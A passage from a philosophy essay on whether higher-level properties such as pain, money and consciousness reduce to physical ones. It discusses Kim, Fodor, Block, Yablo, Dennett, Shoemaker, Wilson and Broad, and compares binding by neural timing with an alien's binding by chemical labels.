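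Block uses a medical case to make the same point. Suppose 50,000 people with arthritis have taken ibuprofen and all felt better. Each of these people also has "arthritis or lupus". If that disjunction were projectible, their records would be evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though the records contain no information about lupus. Kim points out that describing a property with "or" does not by itself make it unprojectible. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but this does not weaken the evidence that emeralds are green, because emeralds from different continents are alike in the relevant ways.

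Suppose researchers find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks they should not expect the same of Martians, whose pains have an entirely different physical basis. Most functionalists accept that psychological regularities hold because of the underlying physical mechanisms. Evidence about the human mechanism is therefore not evidence about the Martian one, and "pain causes anxiety" may be no more of a law than "jade is green".

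This leaves anti-reductionists with a dilemma, which Block states more plainly than Kim does. Given the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the physical states that can realize pain. So whatever objectively supports a prediction about pain supports the same prediction about the list of those states, and either both are natural kinds or neither is. If both are, Fodor has no objection to a bridge law connecting them, and pain reduces to the list. If neither is, there is no general science of pain. There can still be a science of human pain, but it presumably reduces to human neuroscience.

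Kim favours the second option. He calls the result local reduction, and suspects that reductions are usually local even in areas where people take reduction for granted. If humans differed too much for a single reduction to cover them all, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology.

Block had objected years earlier that local reductions leave out the main question of what all pains have in common. Kim thinks that anyone who answers "they all hurt", and understands pain that way, would reject reduction whatever its realizers were like. For a functionalist, he says, pains have in common only that they fit the concept of pain, because they have the right causes and effects. We can then take the word "pain" to pick out the disjunction of all the realizers, or to express a concept to which no single property corresponds. Neither option leaves pain as a distinct,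 irreducible property.

### Why different realizers might still be alike

In a 1997 reply to Kim, Fodor distinguished open lists from closed ones. He thought the list of kinds of jade is closed, because nothing except jadeite and nephrite could be jade. But he thought the list of realizers of pain is open, because silicon creatures could be in pain even if none ever exist. Block thinks this makes matters worse for Fodor, and he seems to be right. If we cannot safely generalise over two minerals, it is hard to see how generalising over an open-ended list would be easier.

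Fodor's more important response was that the special sciences succeed in finding generalisations about physically diverse things, though he admitted that he could not explain why. He asked why there is anything except physics if physics is fundamental. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, takes him to be asking how the special sciences can have autonomous laws if physics is complete in its own domain. Kim could accept that psychologists have been successful but reply that they have been studying humans, so their results are no guide to Martians. Block finds this reply much less plausible for economics and computer science, whose generalisations don't seem restricted to one kind of physical system.

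Block also suggests an explanation of the kind Fodor lacked. In the real world, anything that thinks needs a lot more structure than a teacup, even though teacups can think and talk in Disney films. The laws of nature may allow only a few ways to build a thinker, in which case the realizers of thought have more in common than a bare list of them suggests. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then push things with the same function towards similar solutions. For example, eyes have evolved more than once, and every eye needs a transparent part that lets in light without destroying the information it carries.

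If this is right, some features of a mental state should turn up in creatures with very different brains, while others are accidents of one kind of brain. Block's example of a widespread feature comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that enjoys one piece of fruit will try others that seem similar, and the probability of this falls roughly exponentially as the difference increases. Shepard found this pattern in pigeons' perception of colours and in people's perception of Morse code. He also showed that, on a few simple assumptions about the environment, a good engineer would build it into any creature. Block's example of an accident, which there is little reason to expect in Martians with a different kind of brain, comes from Second World War airmen who flew in unpressurised planes. As their sinuses expanded, they felt again the pain of dental work they had undergone without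 local anaesthetic.

Block concludes that being a natural kind is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to predict. Perception may be a good kind for predicting how creatures generalise from one stimulus to another, but a poor one for predicting where an amputee will feel a missing hand. This considerably weakens Kim's dilemma, which requires a yes or no answer about whether something is a natural kind. It also weakens Fodor's position. If psychological generalisations hold because the realizers are alike, then the disjunction of realizers is less heterogeneous than Fodor claimed. Block accepts this, and thinks there may be no fact of the matter about whether psychology reduces to physics.

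The scope of Block's reply depends on how much of psychology resembles Shepard's example. Pigeons and people share an ancestor and both have neurons, so observations of them alone are weak evidence about a creature with a different sort of brain. The engineering argument is better evidence, but Block admits that Shepard's result is not a model for all of experimental psychology, because people could discover it largely by thinking about what a creature needs.

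### The exclusion argument and the pigeon

Kim also had a causal reason for doubting that higher-level properties are distinct from physical ones. In his 1992 paper he claimed that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it, since otherwise new powers would "magically emerge" at a higher level. This claim is closely related to his causal exclusion argument, which he put forward in the late 1980s. Suppose a woman steps on a nail, feels pain and jerks her foot away, and that a neural property, N, realizes her pain.

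1. Being in pain is a different property from N, and from every other physical property.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. In this case, the woman's having N is sufficient for her foot to move.
3. An event does not have two distinct sufficient causes at the same time unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him.
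4. The movement of the foot is not overdetermined in this way.
5. So the woman's being in pain does not cause her foot to move.

A token physicalist such as Fodor could say that the pain and the neural event are the same event, which certainly moves the foot. Kim would ask whether it does so because it is a pain or because it is an instance of N. Kim thinks the best way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the first premise. Someone could instead reject a different premise or even accept the conclusion, so the argument is not direct evidence that pain is a physical property. But the conclusion is hard to accept, and similar reasoning would apply to predators and money. The reasoning might even apply to N, because the particles in the woman's brain are also sufficient to move her foot. Kim can avoid applying it to N only if N is identical with some arrangement of particles.

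Stephen Yablo rejected the third premise in a 1992 paper on mental causation. He imagined a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch's being scarlet is sufficient for her to peck, but it would be absurd to conclude that its being red makes no difference. Philosophers call red a "determinable" and scarlet one of its "determinates", because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Red and scarlet are distinct properties, but they do not compete the way two bullets do. Yablo proposed that pain is related to its physical realizers in the same way, or at least a similar one, in which case pain does not compete with N either.

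Yablo also thought that red is a better candidate than scarlet for the cause of the pecking. He held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to be sufficient for the effect but no more specific than the effect required. Being scarlet is too specific, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson patch, and being coloured is not specific enough, because she would have ignored a green one. Being red meets both conditions. Similarly, if the woman would have moved her foot whatever had realized her pain, her being in pain is more proportional to the movement than N is. For a more precise effect, such as the exact path her foot took, a detailed neural property might be the better match.

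The comparison between pain and red is open to doubt. According to *Crimson brain, red mind*, the relation between mental and physical properties fails three conditions that determinables and their determinates must meet. One is that determinates of the same determinable exclude each other. No patch is both scarlet and crimson all over, but a creature might have two mechanisms for pain that operate at once. Peter Menzies argues in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* that Yablo's observations have less force than Yablo thought but point towards a better answer, on which causal claims involve a contrast. For example, the patch's being red rather than some other colour might cause Sophie to peck rather than do nothing.

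Proportionality has its own problems. Suppose Sophie also pecks whenever she hears a bell. Being red is then more specific than it had to be, and the proportional cause seems to be something like "the patch is red or a bell rings". To avoid this, Yablo would have to say which disjunctions can be causes, a question much like the one Kim put to Fodor about pain. Neil McDonnell argues in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* that anyone who wants to protect the special sciences from the exclusion argument should rely on something other than proportionality.

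It may be safer to treat proportionality as a merit of explanations rather than a condition on causes. On that view, the patch's being scarlet also caused Sophie to peck, but it is more informative to say that she pecked because it was red. Yablo's more basic point does not depend on proportionality. Red and scarlet are distinct, and both seem relevant to what Sophie does, yet her pecking is not overdetermined in the way the man's death is. The third premise is therefore false as stated. To restore the argument, Kim would have to show that pain and N compete in a way that red and scarlet do not. He may be able to do so if pain and N are not related as determinable and determinate.

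### Explanation, derivation and identity

A philosopher who calls psychology irreducible might mean that psychological explanations are sometimes better than physical ones, that the laws of psychology do not follow from the laws of physics, or that psychological properties are not identical with physical properties. These claims are easy to confuse.

The claim about explanation has the best support. In both Putnam's peg example and Yablo's pigeon example, adding detail makes an explanation worse, at least for some purposes, and Block gives a reason to expect generalisations that hold across different realizers. But a higher-level explanation can be better even if the property it mentions is entirely physical. The shape of the peg explains why it won't fit, and nobody thinks that its shape is separate from the arrangement of its matter. Loewer complains that Fodor wavers between an epistemological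 and a metaphysical understanding of autonomy, and the peg example supports at most the epistemological one.

Fodor's argument mainly concerns derivation. He makes a strong case that the laws of economics can't be derived from physics using bridge laws that pair kinds with kinds. But if we allow disjunctive bridge statements like (4), the physical laws that connect the individual realizers can explain each case in which an economic law holds. Fodor welcomes this, because he thinks the real point of reduction is to describe the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences, and nothing in his argument suggests that we can't do so. Block notes that we can choose whether to call such an explanation a reduction.

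For psychology, even the failure of kind-to-kind derivation is uncertain, because it depends on how widespread multiple realization is. Lawrence Shapiro, among others, denies that it is widespread, and Rosenberg's *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001) discusses Shapiro's attempt to protect the special sciences from the consequences of this denial. The denial threatens their autonomy because people commonly take a science to be autonomous if its categories apply regardless of what things are made of. If pain has much the same neural basis in every creature that feels it, psychology could reduce to neuroscience by Fodor's own standard. Money would still be multiply realized, since people have undoubtedly paid for things in physically different ways.

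Lightweight irreducibility requires non-identity, and the arguments for this establish less than is often thought. If Martians feel pain without having N, then pain is not identical with N, but it may still be identical with the disjunction of all its possible realizers. Under our laws of nature, no creature can have one without the other, so we cannot find a case that shows pain and the disjunction to be distinct. An anti-reductionist can reply that properties may be distinct even if they necessarily go together. Every polygon with three sides has three angles, and vice versa, but having three sides and having three angles seem to be different properties. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on a view about when properties are identical, which multiple realizability does not provide. Some reductionists would also consider the reply irrelevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes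 a view on which questions about identity have no bearing on reduction.

Anti-reductionists often rely on functionalism, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that higher-level properties are not identical to physical ones. If being in pain is having a property with certain causes and effects, and we can describe those causes and effects in physical terms, then pain can be defined without mentioning anything mental, however many realizers it has. Kim adds that having one of several properties is no different from having their disjunction. The case for irreducibility is therefore stronger when a property not only has many realizers but also has a role that is hard to describe in physical terms. Money may be an example, since whether something is money depends largely on whether people expect one another to accept it.

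## Do irreducible higher-level properties add anything basic to the world?

If being money is irreducible, we still need to say what sort of property it is. Irreducible higher-level properties add nothing basic to the world on some accounts and a great deal on others.

### Why a property might not follow from physics

People often call a property irreducible because nobody can deduce from physics which things have it. *Emergence* (2013), an entry in an encyclopaedia of the mind, distinguishes three reasons why this deduction might fail.

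Water boils at 100°C, whereas hydrogen sulphide, a chemically similar compound, boils at about −60°C, so water is unusually cohesive. To deduce this from physics, we first define cohesiveness by what it does: a cohesive substance has parts that attract each other. We then look for something physical that does this. A water molecule is slightly positive on one side and slightly negative on the other, so neighbouring molecules attract each other, strongly enough to explain why water is a liquid at room temperature. This is Kim's procedure, which he called functional reduction.

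We cannot take the first step if a property has a qualitative nature that no list of causes and effects captures. Pain is the usual candidate. We can define it as a state that tissue damage causes and that makes people say "ouch", but this definition seems to leave out that pain hurts. Frank Jackson makes the same point about colour with his story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room. She knows all the physical facts about colour vision, yet she seems to learn something when she first sees a ripe tomato.

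We cannot take the second step if a property has a new causal role, one that nothing physical plays. Suppose water molecules had no charged sides, so physicists predicted that water would be a gas, but it was a liquid anyway. We could still define cohesiveness by what it does, but we would find nothing in the molecules that does it.

The remaining reason is our own limits. A tornado is only moving air, but the weather is so sensitive to tiny differences in earlier conditions that nobody can work out exactly when and where one will form.

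To see which of these matter, imagine that God has created all the particles and made the laws of physics true. Tornadoes will then exist without further effort. But if pain has a qualitative nature, or if cohesiveness has a new causal role, God still has to lay down laws about which physical arrangements have the further property. *Emergence* calls these bridge laws. Unlike Fodor's bridge laws, they are not identities, because they connect distinct properties. A property that depends on such laws is a basic addition to the world, or at least brings one with it. So a qualitative nature or a new causal role suggests heavyweight irreducibility, but our own limits do not.

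We cannot always tell which obstacle we face. Some physicalists, whom Chalmers calls type-B physicalists, agree that nobody can deduce pain from physics but blame the concept of pain. In their view, being in pain is a functional property, just as being a mousetrap is, and we fail to see this for the same sort of reason that Lois Lane fails to see that Clark Kent is Superman. They would therefore class pain with tornadoes. *Emergence* suggests that scientific progress is unlikely to settle this dispute, because the laws of physics are the same on either view.

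Deducing a higher-level property from physics doesn't settle whether it is identical to a physical property. Mousetraps work in many ways, and all they have in common is that a live mouse goes in and a dead or captive one comes out. Someone who knew enough physics could work out which machines are mousetraps. But if we don't identify being a mousetrap with the whole list of possible mechanisms, it is distinct from every physical property even though it is entirely deducible from physics. Lightweight irreducibility is therefore compatible with the sort of reduction Kim had in mind.

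### Real patterns

The most modest account comes from Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, who wanted to say in what sense beliefs are real. He thought that a pattern is real if mentioning it allows us to describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Consider this string of 32 binary digits:

0101 0111 0101 0101 0001 0101 0101 0101

The pair 01 repeats throughout, except that the seventh and eighteenth digits are wrong. It takes 32 bits to send the string digit by digit. Suppose instead that the sender and receiver have agreed on a code, in which two bits give the pair, three bits give the number of exceptions, and five bits give the position of each exception (since 2⁵ = 32). The length of a message with *k* exceptions is then

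5 + 5*k* bits,

which comes to 15 bits for this string. With five exceptions the message takes 30 bits and still saves a little. With six it takes 35 bits, so this code is no longer any help, though a cleverer one might be. For Dennett, it is enough that some shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

It would be cheating to agree that the letter A stands for this string and then send "A", because a general system of names would need a different name for each of the 2³² possible strings. In the worst case, the name would be as long as the string.

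Dennett's example uses pictures made of 900 dots, all printed by a program that draws black squares and then adds random errors. In most of the pictures the squares are easy to see, but one has so many errors that listing them takes at least as long as listing all the dots. Dennett is inclined to say that this picture contains no pattern, even though it came from the same program.

He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns or stays on, and every other cell turns or stays off. The cells never move, but a certain group of five, called a glider, reappears every four ticks a little further along a diagonal, and anyone watching will say that it travels. People have shown that one could, in principle, build a computer out of gliders and similar objects, and that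 it could play chess. It would need about ten trillion cells, and with cells a millimetre wide the screen would be three kilometres across. Someone who realised it was playing chess could predict a good deal of its future by working out White's best move.

The rule for cells fixes everything that happens on the grid, so we need no extra law about gliders or chess. Real patterns are therefore not basic. It is less clear whether they are distinct from physical properties. Dennett leaves aside the ultimate metaphysical status of patterns and asks only whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity. Some real patterns are reducible, since we could define being a glider by listing the few arrangements of five cells that gliders take. Playing chess is much harder to define in terms of cells, and machines that contain no such cells can do it too. We can use Dennett's test to decide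 which higher-level properties to take seriously, but we also need an argument like Fodor's to show that any of them is irreducible.

Some readers took Dennett to mean that beliefs have no effects. He replied with the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters does. He thinks that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power.

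More surprisingly, Dennett thinks two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Suppose Jones and Brown both predict what Ella will do from what they take her to believe and want. They usually agree, and each is right often enough to get rich by betting. But they sometimes disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself, and each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about whose account describes her real beliefs. It would be strange to say this of a basic property such as charge, because if two physicists disagree about whether a particle is charged, at least one of them is wrong.

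### A share of the physical powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson independently developed a more detailed account of what makes a higher-level property distinct. They start from the idea that a property gives its owner causal powers. Being red gives a patch the power to make Sophie the pigeon peck. Being scarlet gives it that power and also the power to attract a fussier pigeon that pecks only at scarlet. On their account, one property realizes another when it gives its owner all the powers that the other does, plus some additional ones.

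To apply this to pain, suppose that a neural property, N, gives a woman four powers: to jerk her foot away, to cry out, to produce a certain picture on a brain scan, and to be soothed by aspirin. A silicon property gives a Martian the first two powers, but it shows up on a different scanner, and aspirin does nothing for the Martian. Being in pain brings only the two powers they share, so it is a different property from N and from the silicon property, which each bring more. But pain adds no powers, because N already gives the woman both of these.

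This also offers an answer to Kim's exclusion argument. If a hiker's left boot leaves a print in the mud, her pair of boots also made the print, but they are not rival causes. Similarly, pain and N need not compete as causes if the powers of one are part of the powers of the other.

A reductionist may deny that this makes pain irreducible. If all of pain's powers are physical, they may say, then pain is a less specific physical property, much as red is a less specific colour than scarlet. The anti-reductionist can reply that physicists have no term for it. But both sides agree about what powers there are and where they come from, and they differ mainly over what counts as a physical property. Because they disagree about so little, pain is unlikely to be a basic part of the world.

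A more important difficulty is that there might be more to a property than its powers. Suppose a dualist thinks that the hurtfulness of pain is a basic quality that makes no difference to what anyone does. She can accept that pain brings no new powers. The account therefore guarantees lightweight irreducibility only if there is nothing more to a property than its powers. The terminology can hide this, because similar terms are used for different things. Wilson calls a property "weakly emergent" if it meets her condition about powers, and she considers this compatible with physicalism. In *Emergence*, "weak ontological emergence" refers to properties with a qualitative nature but no new powers, and these are incompatible with physicalism.

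### Naturalness as a basic fact

On both Dennett's account of patterns and Shoemaker's account of subsets, physics determines which higher-level properties matter. Some metaphysicians doubt that it can, partly because of a problem with Lewis's proposal that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in perfectly natural terms. The property of having either an electron's charge or a proton's mass has a very short definition, but it is a pointless way to group things. Being a labrador would need an enormously long definition, perhaps an infinite one, so it is less natural by Lewis's measure.

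Dennett's test is also about length, but it gives a more sensible result here. Dennett asks how much using a property shortens our descriptions of other things, whereas Lewis asks how long it takes to describe the property itself. The definition of "labrador" may be long, but there are millions of labradors, and the word conveys a lot about each one.

According to Lee, the trouble with Lewis's measure led Hawthorne to treat higher-level naturalness as basic. Schaffer also treats naturalness as basic, but as a matter of degree. He starts from the comparison "more natural than", and the perfectly natural properties are those at one end of the scale. Armstrong, on Lee's reading, goes further and counts being a tree as natural outright rather than to some degree.

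These views differ in what they add to the world. If being a tree is a universal in its own right, the property is basic and its irreducibility is heavyweight. But if naturalness comes in basic degrees, being a tree might have a complete definition in physical terms. The only basic addition to the physical world would then be a ranking of groups by naturalness, in which trees rank above grue things.

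Lee makes four objections to basic naturalness at higher levels. The first is that it conflicts with the spirit of reductionism. This is a good reason for a reductive materialist to avoid it, but not for anyone else.

Lee's second objection is about knowledge. His unconscious observer knows every physical fact and every definition. If even this observer can't tell that labradors form a more natural group than grue things, it is hard to see how we could. Lee adds that many different rankings of higher-level properties would be compatible with the same physical facts. Philosophers of science have long worried that our possible observations don't settle what the microscopic world is like. On the view Lee is criticizing, the microscopic facts wouldn't settle what the large-scale patterns are either.

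The best answer is that we don't deduce the naturalness of charge from anything either. Physicists count charge as natural because theories that mention it are simple and successful, and the observer could judge the naturalness of being a labrador in the same way. But charge helps to predict things that we could not otherwise predict, while physics already predicts everything that labradors will do, at least for this observer. Success in prediction therefore would not show that the naturalness of being a labrador is a further fact. Someone might add that the physical facts necessitate the ranking. That would leave only one possible ranking, but the observer would still have no way to find out which one it is.

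Lee's third objection is that we expect natural properties to figure in causal explanations, and higher-level causal patterns surely depend on what happens at the physical level. If naturalness does not depend on the physical level, then either it has little to do with explanation or the causal patterns are also basic. A defender could reply that the physical facts determine all the regularities, including those involving unnatural properties like grue, while basic naturalness determines which regularities are explanatory. This keeps the connection between naturalness and explanation without introducing new forces. But it has the odd result that being a labrador might have explained nothing about a dog's liking for water, even if all the physical facts had been the same.

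Finally, Lee objects that basic facts would presumably be precise, and he finds it hard to believe that there is a precise fact about whether being a labrador is more natural than being a rhododendron. A good reply is that a ranking can be precise without ranking every pair. For example, if one box is longer and another is wider, neither fits inside the other, and that fact is precise. Schaffer could similarly say that both properties are more natural than being grue, but that neither is more natural than the other.

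The objections about knowledge and explanation are the serious ones, and the answers to them are rather weak. These objections also affect the comparison between consciousness and the alien's way of pooling information. If naturalness is basic, Lee's unconscious observer might miss that consciousness is far more natural. But it might equally miss the reverse, and we are no better placed than the observer to find out. So basic naturalness would undermine Lee's argument for treating the two as equals without giving us any reason to rank consciousness higher.

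### New causal powers

The account that adds the most to the world is strong emergence, which says that a complex thing has powers that do not come from the physical properties of its parts. Its best-known defender, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, contrasted it with mechanism in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Mechanism is the view that we could, in theory, deduce everything else from one law for particles and one for combining them. Broad admired mechanism's tidiness but saw no reason to think it must be true.

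Broad pictured the world as a series of levels, with things at each level made of things from the level below. He sorted the properties of living bodies into three groups. They share some properties, such as mass, with everything at lower levels. Others are found only in living bodies, but we could in theory deduce them from the structure of the body and the behaviour of its parts. He thought this was true of much of the heart's beating. He called a property an "ultimate characteristic" if it is found only at one level and we could not deduce it even in theory. His tentative example was the power to reproduce. A "trans-ordinal law" would connect certain chemical arrangements with this power, and nothing at the chemical level would explain why the law holds.

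Broad saw nothing "mysterious or unscientific" about such laws. Once scientists had discovered one, they could use it to make predictions like any other law. They would just have to find a living thing before they could discover it.

Broad was much more confident about the laws in this group that connect microscopic events with qualities such as colour and smell. We can describe a motion nobody has seen by giving its direction and speed, but nobody could form the idea of sky-blue without having seen it, however much they thought about the other colours. So even someone who knew that vibrations of some kind go with colours could not predict that this particular vibration goes with sky-blue. For properties such as breathing, Broad admitted that we can never prove the law is irreducible, because we may not know enough about the microscopic structure or be good enough at mathematics. He had therefore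 already noticed all three obstacles to deduction, and he thought we could rule out our own limits as the reason deduction fails only when the property is qualitative.

Broad was wise to be cautious about breathing. In his day nobody could explain from physics how chemical compounds behave, and he thought that chemists too might be dealing with ultimate characteristics. Physicists later explained much of this behaviour. Kistler concludes in *The Material Mind* (2025) that a property usually seems emergent only relative to the theories of the time, and that we should expect later theories to reduce it. He still allows for emergent properties, but prefers to drop irreducibility from the definition, so that an emergent property can be new in a complex system, fully real, and open to a reductive explanation. Such a property need not be irreducible even in the lightweight sense.

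If water were cohesive for no physical reason, cohesiveness could still be defined as having parts that attract each other, and the attraction would be the basic addition to the world. This makes strong emergence the easiest of these views to test, because a physicist who added up the known forces would wrongly predict what water does. According to *Emergence*, philosophers commonly think that physics has progressed far enough to rule out powers like this attraction.

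| Account | Is the property distinct from physical properties? | Do physical facts fix it? | Is it basic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patterns (Dennett) | Sometimes; the test does not say | Yes, though they may leave a choice between rival patterns | No |
| Share of physical powers (Shoemaker, Wilson) | Yes, since it brings fewer powers than any of its realizers | Yes | No, provided its powers exhaust its nature |
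| Graded naturalness (Schaffer, Hawthorne) | Not necessarily | They may fix the property but do not explain how natural it is | The property need not be, but its naturalness is |
| Higher-level universals (Armstrong, on Lee's reading) | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Strong emergence (Broad) | Yes | Only together with further laws | Yes, or it depends on a new power that is |

### Kim's charge of collapse

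In the early 1990s Kim argued that there is no stable position in the middle of this range. Non-reductive physicalists say that mental properties depend on physical ones, are irreducible, and affect what happens. Broad and his allies made the same claims, and Kim thought that anyone who seriously holds them is an emergentist.

He reasoned roughly as follows. A real property must have causal powers, since otherwise there would be little point in believing in it. If a mental property is irreducible, its powers must also be irreducible, meaning they go beyond the powers of its physical basis. Mental properties plainly affect bodies, as when a pain makes a foot move. So if they are irreducible, powers that physics leaves out interfere with the movements of physical things. This is strong emergence, and it contradicts the physicalist's belief that physics is complete.

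The argument's weak step is the inference from irreducible properties to irreducible powers. If Shoemaker and Wilson are right, pain is distinct from N because it has only some of N's powers. When the woman's pain moves her foot, it adds no power that N had not already given her. The argument also fails for Dennett's patterns. "Free Lunch" draws a crowd because of its meaning, but every particle in the crowd still obeys the laws of physics.

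Kim could reply that a property with no powers of its own is not worth calling irreducible, so non-reductive physicalists must choose between emergentism and reduction. This is a fair objection to anyone who hoped that irreducible properties would do something that physical properties cannot. But it is not an objection to lightweight irreducibility, which is only the view that some properties are distinct from physical ones and add nothing basic. If Kim would call that reduction, the disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "reduction".

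Non-reductive physicalists must do more than reject new causal powers, since a dualist who thinks painfulness is a quality without effects rejects them too. They must also claim that no further laws are needed to connect the physical facts with the mental ones. The same kind of claim is easy to accept for money and mousetraps, but the dualist denies it for consciousness, and an account of causal powers gives her no reason to change her mind.

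### Do derivative properties cost anything?

Even if lightweight properties are not basic, a reductionist may feel that there are too many of them. Ockham's razor is the principle that we should not multiply entities without necessity, and a theory that contains money, predators and pains as well as physical properties seems to contain more than it has to. In 2015, Schaffer proposed replacing the Razor with what he calls the Laser, the principle that we should not multiply *fundamental* entities without necessity. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *The Razor and the Laser*, explain that the Laser is meant to separate what a theory is committed to from what counts against it. Under the Laser, a theory that includes derivative entities is committed to them, but they do not count against it.

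If Schaffer is right, heavyweight properties count against a theory and lightweight ones do not. Basic naturalness is an awkward case because it need not involve any extra properties. Finocchiaro (2020) describes a second kind of economy, which concerns a theory's undefined terms rather than the entities it mentions. Schaffer's view of naturalness needs many more basic facts than Lewis's theory, but no more undefined terms. It takes "more natural than" as undefined and then defines a property as perfectly natural if no other property is more natural.

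Several philosophers have objected to the Laser. Baron and Tallant (2018) point out that the Razor already implies the Laser, at least as Schaffer first worded it, because anyone who avoids all unnecessary entities also avoids unnecessary fundamental ones. The disagreement is therefore over whether we may add derivative entities freely. Thunder, in *There is no reason to replace the Razor with the Laser* (2021), identifies seven arguments for the Laser and rejects them all. In *Why Ockham's Razor should be preferred to the Laser*, Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra criticise Schaffer's and Karen Bennett's arguments and describe two cases that the Razor seems to handle better.

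A simple case causes trouble for the Laser. A detective finds one set of footprints and concludes that there was one burglar. The theory that there were two burglars, and that the second left no trace, would be worse, although burglars are not fundamental entities. A defender of the Laser might reply that the second burglar requires a different arrangement of particles, for which the detective has no evidence. By contrast, once we have accepted all the particles and how they behave, we don't have to assume anything further to accept that there is money or that some animals are predators.

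We can express this in terms of probability. If A necessitates B, then

P(A and B) = P(A),

so someone who already accepts A takes no additional risk by accepting B. This supports part of what Schaffer wanted, but it doesn't distinguish derivative properties from basic ones. Suppose someone holds that consciousness is a basic property that certain brain states bring with them in every possible world. On this view the physical facts necessitate the facts about consciousness, so by the same reasoning consciousness would cost nothing. Yet it would be exactly the sort of addition that the Laser tells us to avoid. Schaffer therefore needs a notion of the derivative that is stronger than necessitation, just as a definition of lightweight irreducibility needs more than supervenience.

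The dispute may matter less than it seems for the properties that scientists study. Even the Razor allows entities that we need, and if the best explanation of why silver coins vanished from people's change mentions money, then money is arguably one of them. A strict reductionist will answer that we need only the word, since the explanation would work just as well if "money" picked out a long list of physical arrangements. Neither principle settles that argument. The Laser doesn't count derivative properties against a theory, but the reductionist doubts that anything could be both derivative and distinct from the physical.

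## Does anti-reductionism make irreducible properties abundant?

Anti-reductionists give much the same reasons for calling money, predators and memories irreducible. Physically different things can be money, for example, and an explanation that mentions money is often better than one that describes every particle. Neither reason involves experience, so if they are good reasons, they may apply equally well to whatever the unconscious alien has in place of consciousness.

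Lee does not argue this way. His draft assumes reductive materialism, and so does a chapter he published in 2014 about consciousness as a source of knowledge. A reviewer of that chapter, in The Brains Blog's *On Some Current Controversies in Philosophy of Mind*, objects that Lee never makes it plausible that there could be unconscious creatures functionally equivalent to humans. The argument from anti-reductionism is a reconstruction, which combines Lee's alien with the reasons that Fodor and his allies give:

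1. A higher-level property is irreducible if physically different things can have it and it figures in good explanations.
2. Very many properties meet these conditions.
3. The alien's analogue of consciousness meets them.
4. So if consciousness is irreducible because it meets these conditions, the alien's analogue is irreducible too, and irreducibility does not set the two apart.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that very many properties meet the conditions. The claim still matters because someone who thinks irreducible properties are rare might expect the alien's property not to be one of them.

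The conditions are a simplified version of a popular view. *Can Reductive Explanations Be Constructed A Priori?* notes that Block wrote of an "anti-reductionist consensus" in 1997. Feser (2023), in *Cartwright on reductionism in science*, describes how reductionists lowered their aims. They first hoped to identify every type of thing in the higher-level sciences with a physical type, as in the stock example of temperature and mean kinetic energy. Later they claimed only that each particular event is physical, and then only supervenience. This retreat concerned the sciences in general, so it doesn't treat consciousness as a special case.

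A reductionist can still object that a higher-level property might be identical to the whole list of its possible realizers. But this objection applies equally to consciousness and the alien's property, so anyone who accepts it must give up this way of showing that either is irreducible.

### Timing and labels

We need more detail about the two properties to compare them. Suppose a woman sees a red cup next to a blue plate, and separate parts of her brain register the colours and the shapes. Her brain has to match red with the cup and blue with the plate. The cells that respond to red fire in step with the cells that respond to the cup, while the cells for blue and for the plate fire together in a different rhythm. Other parts of her brain combine signals that arrive in the same rhythm. Each signal in the alien's body carries a chemical label instead of a rhythm, and the alien's other faculties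 combine signals whose labels match.

Three properties are involved:

- **C** is combining information from separate faculties, by whatever means. The woman and the alien both have it.
- **H** is combining information by timing. Humans have it and the alien does not.
- **A** is combining information by labels. The alien has it and humans do not.

Restaurants face a similar problem in getting the right dishes to the right table. In one restaurant, the cooks finish all of a table's dishes at the same moment. In another, every plate carries a ticket with a table number. The tickets don't have to be paper, and similarly H doesn't require neurons. Electronic circuits could provide the timing, and digital codes could serve as labels.

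Suppose, finally, that consciousness is H. The usual reasons for thinking that H is irreducible then have exact counterparts for A.

| Reason for calling a property irreducible | Timing (H) | Labels (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Physically different things can have it (Fodor) | Neurons or circuits can keep the beat | Molecules or digital codes can be the labels |
| It gives a better explanation than the physical details do (Putnam) | When the signals for two objects fall into step, the subject mixes up their features | When two objects get the same label, the subject mixes up their features |
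| It is specific enough for the effect and no more specific than that (Yablo) | She would have made the same mistake if circuits had kept the beat | It would have made the same mistake with digital labels |
| It brings only some of the powers of each realizer (Shoemaker and Wilson) | It brings the power to combine signals that arrive in step, but not a neuron's sensitivity to drugs | It brings the power to combine signals with matching labels, but not a molecule's sensitivity to heat |

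The explanations that mention A are not trivial. If the alien has only fifty labels, it will start to make mistakes at fifty-one objects, because two of them must then share a label. We could not predict this from C, since a creature that combines information by timing has no labels to run out of. A is therefore useful to an alien psychologist for the same sort of reason that H is useful to a human one.

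Consciousness may not be H, because H could be too abstract. Silicon circuits might have H and still lack something that consciousness needs. A post on Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind, points out that neural processing relies on many low-level mechanisms, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, and that we probably can't copy these without copying the chemistry. In a 2025 paper, summarised in SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block suggests that consciousness may require the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations, and not just the computations.

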